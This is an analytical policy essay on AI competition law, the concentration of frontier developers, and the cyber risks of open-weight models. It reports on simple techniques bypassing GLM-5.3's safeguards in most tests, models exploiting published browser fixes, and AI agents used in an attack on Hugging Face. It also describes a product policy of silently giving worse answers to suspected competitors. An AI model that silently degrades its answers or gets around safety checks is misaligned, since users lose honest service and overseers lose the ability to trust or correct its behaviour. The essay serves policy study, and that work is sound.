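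The US Department of Justice, which enforces competition law alongside the FTC, has started asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Officials have asked whether Nvidia would capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report that NDTV carried as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Stan (2026) covered the report on 28 October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. CNBC separately reported that the department had asked Nvidia for information, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may lead to nothing. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

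European authorities may also take an interest, because the founders are French and half the staff work in Paris (Euronews, 2026). A European review can be hard for outsiders to detect at first. When Nvidia was trying to buy the British chip designer Arm, it told Fortune (2021) that talks with the European Commission before a formal filing can take several months.

The precedents are mixed. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it. But in 2024 the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use AI chips efficiently. That deal was too small for automatic EU review, so Italy had to refer it, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Nvidia’s $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny* (2024). The rights group ARTICLE 19 had asked for an in-depth investigation, arguing that the purchase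 would strengthen Nvidia's dominance in chips (ARTICLE 19, *European Commission*).

In late 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a chip start-up, and hired Groq's engineers without buying the company. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote that the deal seemed designed "to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026). Reuters' sources say the Justice Department has since examined whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, ordinary antitrust law might apply even without a merger.

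### How long a case takes

French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In July 2026 the French authority said its investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). By then it had lasted almost three years, long enough for developers to release several generations of frontier models. Kirkwood wrote in December 2025 that efforts against Nvidia had "largely stalled", even though authorities in the United States, Britain, the EU, France, South Korea and China had looked into its conduct.

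The Justice Department's search case against Google took almost five years to reach a remedy. The department sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 a judge ruled that Google had broken the law by paying billions of dollars to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and banned exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini chatbot, but he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed.

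The remedy still had some use despite the delay. ChatGPT didn't exist when the case began, but the judge could take chatbots into account when he wrote the order. The order also covers two advantages that provenance rules don't address, private user data and default placement. But Google had nearly five years to use both to build AI products.

Rules set in advance would work faster once in place, but a legislature has to pass them first. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI does not change too quickly for such rules, because the layers of the industry change much more slowly than the models do. Their argument has held up reasonably well for chips and cloud computing, but it fits the models less well because the lead there has changed several times within a year.

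### What a court can't share out

Corrigan's best historical example is the AT&T settlement that Mayer-Schoenberger also cites. It released more than 7,800 patents, and economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. It also shows that remedies work most easily when they share things many companies can use at once, such as patents, search data or software. Computing power is harder to share because a chip-hour used by one developer is unavailable to others.

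Lower prices would help some developers more than others. Suppose separation and easier switching cut the price of computing by 20%. The final training run of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations would cost $180 million instead of about $225 million. MiniMax and Z.ai would each save $28 million to $44 million a year on research, a real help to companies already close behind. A university without $180 million still couldn't train the model. OpenAI, with a planned $50 billion compute budget, would save up to $10 billion and could spend it on more chips.

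Breaking up the largest companies wouldn't create a new frontier developer either, and it could weaken an existing one. If Google had to sell its cloud business, Google DeepMind would have to pay market prices for computing, as Anthropic does, and would lose profits that help fund its research. The number of strong competitors might then stay the same or fall.

Wheeler would reply that this is the wrong test, because most of AI's economic value will come from applications. By that standard, competition law succeeds if the contract-drafting start-up can get computing and models on fair terms and survive, even if no new company joins the leading developers. In Seger and colleagues' terms, such remedies mainly widen the use of AI and the building of products with it, and only slightly widen the development of frontier models.

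Competition law also affects safety only indirectly. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a company with no serious competitors has less reason to fix an inaccurate or biased product, but they don't claim that competition would guarantee a fix. There is a separate dispute over whether more competitors would also race harder and test less.

Borders limit these remedies too, though less in merger cases. The European Commission can block a merger between two American companies that sell in Europe, and they would risk heavy fines if they went ahead. It would find it much harder to make an American company separate its cloud business from its AI laboratory, and the US government would probably retaliate. An American order against Amazon or Microsoft would leave Alibaba free to sell chips, cloud computing and models together. Wheeler accepts that no country can solve this alone and asks democratic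 governments for compatible, though not necessarily identical, rules.

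## Does wider access make frontier AI less safe?

Public compute, shared data and fairer cloud prices would give more people access to capable AI. Some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, may be safer if fewer people have them. If so, the argument's two goals conflict, and a policy that widens access could make AI less safe.

The risk from wider access depends on what people get access to. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) points out that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, and can limit which functions they use. He calls this structured access, and staged access is one version of it. The developer can later remove a function that turns out to be dangerous, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

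Publishing only part of a model doesn't avoid the choice between access and safety. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT wrote offensive replies, so they released it without the code for the final step, which produces text. Some users couldn't run the chatbot, while others found substitute code online and got it working.

### Why fewer developers might be safer

Regulators can watch a few companies more easily than many. A regulator with 50 inspectors could assign ten to each of five developers, but only one to each of fifty. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, adds that developers can hardly hide the huge data centres that frontier training needs, and that the size of a training run gives regulators an early sign of how capable the model may be.

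More developers also means a greater chance that at least one is careless. Suppose each has a 5% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty. This assumes that all twenty can build a dangerous model and that their mistakes are independent.

Kembery doubts that oversight will stay this easy. He cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in five years, and no regulator could watch everyone able to spend that much. Concentration helps oversight only at the frontier, and only until cheaper models gain the abilities that worry regulators.

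The other main argument is that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accept in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that publishing ordinary software has usually helped defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find bugs and programmers fix them. They expect the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models improve. An attacker with the weights can remove the safeguards or train the model to do new harmful things. Faults in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix than bugs in ordinary software, and a criminal has no reason to install the safer version.

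They conclude only that developers should not publish some highly capable models, "at least not initially". A model could become safe to publish later, once society has better defences. They also thought that the models of 2023 were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. So their argument depends on how capable a model is and how well prepared society is, and both have changed a lot since.

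### Why concentration might be dangerous

People who want a more open frontier say that outsiders catch mistakes insiders miss. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because skilled people could openly challenge one another's assumptions. He wants a "research commons" with enough computing power for independent scientists to work near the frontier, and he has a stake in the proposal because he is helping to set one up.

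Shevlane argues that a developer can let academics run tests on a private model's inner workings without giving them the model file. This would address much of Konwinski's concern, but only as long as the developer allows the tests. Even the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lost early access to new models for several weeks in 2026.

Concentration can also make failures larger. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on British AI regulation, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) compare the leading AI developers with the largest banks. They worry that if most businesses rely on a handful of models, a fault in one could damage much of the economy at once.

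Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to sort urgent referrals, and any model has a 1% chance per year of a fault that disables it. If all the hospitals use the same model, there is a 1% chance each year that they all lose the service at once. If they divide equally among ten models that fail independently, the average number of hospitals affected stays the same, but the chance that more than ten lose the service in one year is below half a percent. Models trained on similar data may share faults, which would weaken this protection.

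The bank comparison is therefore a reason to inspect big developers closely, but it doesn't show that having only a few of them is desirable. Ritchie and colleagues separately argue for regulating developers directly, because developers understand their models better than customers do and can change the training when they find a dangerous ability.

Somebody has to decide who may use a powerful tool, and when there are few developers, few people make that decision. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which a product could silently give worse answers when a customer seemed to be using it to train a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's belief that the decision was its to make.

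Governments can misjudge access too. In June 2026, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when a Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that the open model could match Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks for AI agents. Opus 4.8 was among the best Claude models still on sale, so for those weeks Anthropic's customers had little advantage over anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2.

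### How far open models trail on hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measured the delay for cyber abilities. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about equally well when they came out. The delay is the time between the closed model's release and the open model's.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst could solve to ones that usually need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the second test less weight because it has few such simulations, and because a model may stall from losing track of a long plan rather than from lacking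 hacking skill.

Another estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index that combines several cyber tests. A further estimate, from CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, compares general ability across five fields.

| Tester | Open model | What the test covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
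| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step simulated attack | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five fields | About 8 |

AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber ability seems to have narrowed. The institute thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't adjust its tools to get the best out of them. It also warned that it couldn't predict from these results whether open models would match the sudden improvement that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed in April 2026.

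For a few weeks, Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, seemed to lag well behind the leading American models at hacking. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests this may be because of how Kimi K3 was trained. The White House's science adviser had accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught it little about hacking. If that is right, filters on a closed model also slow its imitators.

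Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August weakens that hope. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a test of the same kind, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Anthropic had never offered Mythos Preview to the public, yet a competitor matched it on this test four to five months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic ran the comparison and has a commercial interest in alarm about open competitors, but US government testers also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

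### What open release has done so far

Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. So a criminal who wants help with hacking can easily get it from an open model, though it is harder to establish whether many have done so.

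In the autumn, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month and little had visibly changed. A few weeks later, there was a rush of serious software flaws that people named "Black October". Lambert reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He still expected a hard period of repairs rather than a collapse of public infrastructure, but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" was probably the wrong word.

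His evidence doesn't settle the question. More published flaws can mean defenders are finding them faster, and he suspects much of the work is going on out of sight. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department, but doesn't name the models, so the attackers could have used open models, closed ones or both. An open model's developer can't see what people do with their copies, while a closed model's developer can at least count the accounts it shuts down for abuse. A lack of known harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones.

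In an experiment reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 used Mozilla's published repairs to its Firefox browser to work out how to attack users who hadn't yet received them. This took about $1,000 of computing. Lambert replies that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, since a criminal must also get victims to visit a harmful website.

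Defenders benefit from the same models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder. An organisation that runs such a model itself also keeps its records private and can't lose the service during an emergency. Open models are also cheaper. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. These savings help attackers too, but a hospital with a small security budget may gain more from them than a well-funded criminal group.

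### What a few months' head start is worth

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations that defend important software. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Much of this benefit can reach people outside the programme. If a partner finds a flaw in a widely used browser and the maker repairs it, every user who installs the update is safer. But a small company that wrote its own billing software gets no such help with that software unless it has access too.

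Anthropic later limited Mythos 5 in a similar way, as OpenAI did with the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. No law required either company to do this. A law could require every developer in its territory to set such limits, but it couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing a comparable model from Beijing, so it would only delay the spread of such capabilities.

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 January that can break into well-defended networks, and open models match it between 1 May and 1 August. If the law keeps the hacking functions from the public but lets defenders use them at once, defenders get four to seven months with a tool that most criminals lack. If the law holds the model back from everyone for two months of testing, defenders get two to five months. This assumes that foreign developers don't slow down when the American model stays private, and GLM-5.3 suggests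 that they may not. A rule meant to delay dangerous abilities should therefore give defenders early access, even while testing continues.

A law that let only defenders use the newest hacking capabilities would always keep them some months ahead of anyone who had only open models. Each head start would be temporary, but a new one would begin with every stronger model. The law wouldn't stop a hostile government with its own frontier developer.

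The next head start may already be running out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models had broken into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. They succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) put the median cost of a run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. If open models follow four to seven months later, criminals could have a comparable tool between January and April 2027.

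Breaking into real networks may be harder than breaking into the simulation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But many real companies have old, badly maintained systems that Zero Energy lacked, which would make them easier targets.

Defenders need to use the time to install repairs as well as find flaws. A software company that learned of 200 flaws and could repair ten a week would need 20 weeks, or about four and a half months, which is longer than the shortest estimate of the gap. Customers would then have to install the updates. As the Firefox experiment showed, publishing a repair can itself reveal the flaw, so the days after publication are especially dangerous for anybody who updates slowly.

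Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also wants them to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, take old machines offline if nobody can repair them, keep tested backups, and practise isolating an infected system while essential services continue. Peter Haigh of the NCSC admits that none of this advice is new. Many organisations haven't followed it for years, and a few extra months won't help them unless someone pays for the work or requires it.

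A government could go further and forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability. Seger and colleagues want governments to enforce safety measures on open models when the stakes are high enough. But the strongest open models in these tests all came from China, so an American or European ban would mainly remove domestic alternatives to them. Ritchie and colleagues warn that overly strict rules in Britain could similarly deny people the technology without greatly reducing the risk worldwide. A ban would make much more sense if China adopted one too.

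### Does more competition mean less testing?

Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues argue in *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) that competition gives frontier companies a reason to test too little and understate risks so that they can release models sooner. They don't measure the effect of competition on testing. They propose replacing general-purpose models with many specialised ones and a program that sends each question to the most suitable one. Several of the researchers work at Martian, a company that would benefit from that change.

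It is still plausible that competition makes developers hurry. If a developer's nearest competitor is a year behind, an extra month of testing mostly delays income, because customers have nowhere better to go. If the competitor is a month behind, the same delay may lose those customers. The pressure to hurry therefore depends more on how close competitors are than on how many there are, so two equally advanced companies could race harder than ten spread over several years of progress.

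Google and OpenAI have repeatedly taken the lead from each other, so the industry is already racing even with very few leaders. One more company at the front might add little pressure to race. Policies that widen access by making existing models cheaper to use, or by offering a public chatbot a year behind the frontier, would probably add almost none.

Companies' behaviour gives mixed evidence about competitive pressure. Zuckerberg's claim that a delay of "even a month" could endanger the American lead suggests that some executives feel it, and Amodei's request that competitors slow down together suggests that slowing down alone would put a company at a disadvantage. But Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, Meta delayed Muse, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra soon after the attack on Hugging Face, all with strong competitors close behind. However, a company that holds back one model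 can keep selling its others.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how long each developer tested each model, what it found, and how close its competitors were at the time. They would also have to separate the effect of competition from that of better tools, since a developer that uses AI to write code and run tests can release models faster without testing less. These examples aren't enough to do that, but they show that competition doesn't always prevent a delay.

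Reducing the number of developers would be a crude way to prevent a race, because even two can race each other. A law that required the same minimum testing from every developer would let each take the time to test without losing customers to a competitor in the same market that rushed. It wouldn't protect them from exempt developers abroad, which is what Zuckerberg worries about.

### Who decides who gets access

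*Democratising AI: Multiple Meanings, Goals, and Methods* (2023) separates four meanings of democratising AI and argues that a public decision to restrict a model makes governance more democratic, even though fewer people can use the model. Such a restriction looks undemocratic if democracy means giving everyone the technology.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that every restriction is an attack on democracy. It also shows that open release is a decision a few people make for everybody. Z.ai's managers decided that anyone could have GLM-5.3, and no later vote can reverse that, whereas a legislature that restricts a model can lift the restriction the next year.

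The reply doesn't justify the restrictions of 2026, because no country's public decided on them. Anthropic chose the partners for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI chose the testers for Astra's cyber functions. The White House picked the first customers for GPT-5.6 by making a request. American voters elected the government that made this request, but they had no rules to debate.

Shevlane anticipated part of this problem, writing that structured access need not give technology companies all the power, because other bodies could make the decisions or governments could regulate them. A legislature could, for example, define who counts as a defender, let any hospital, water company or maintainer of free software apply, and require written reasons for a refusal. It could also reserve places for defenders from allied countries, who can't vote in its elections.

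Such a law could also make each restriction expire. After GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on the browser test, keeping that level of skill from ordinary security staff no longer kept it from capable criminals. The restriction still had some use against amateurs, who would find an app easier than running their own model. But at that point a restriction may mainly leave defenders who obey the rules with weaker tools than attackers. An independent body such as AISI could test open models every few months and report when they had caught up, and lawmakers could then decide whether to keep the limit.
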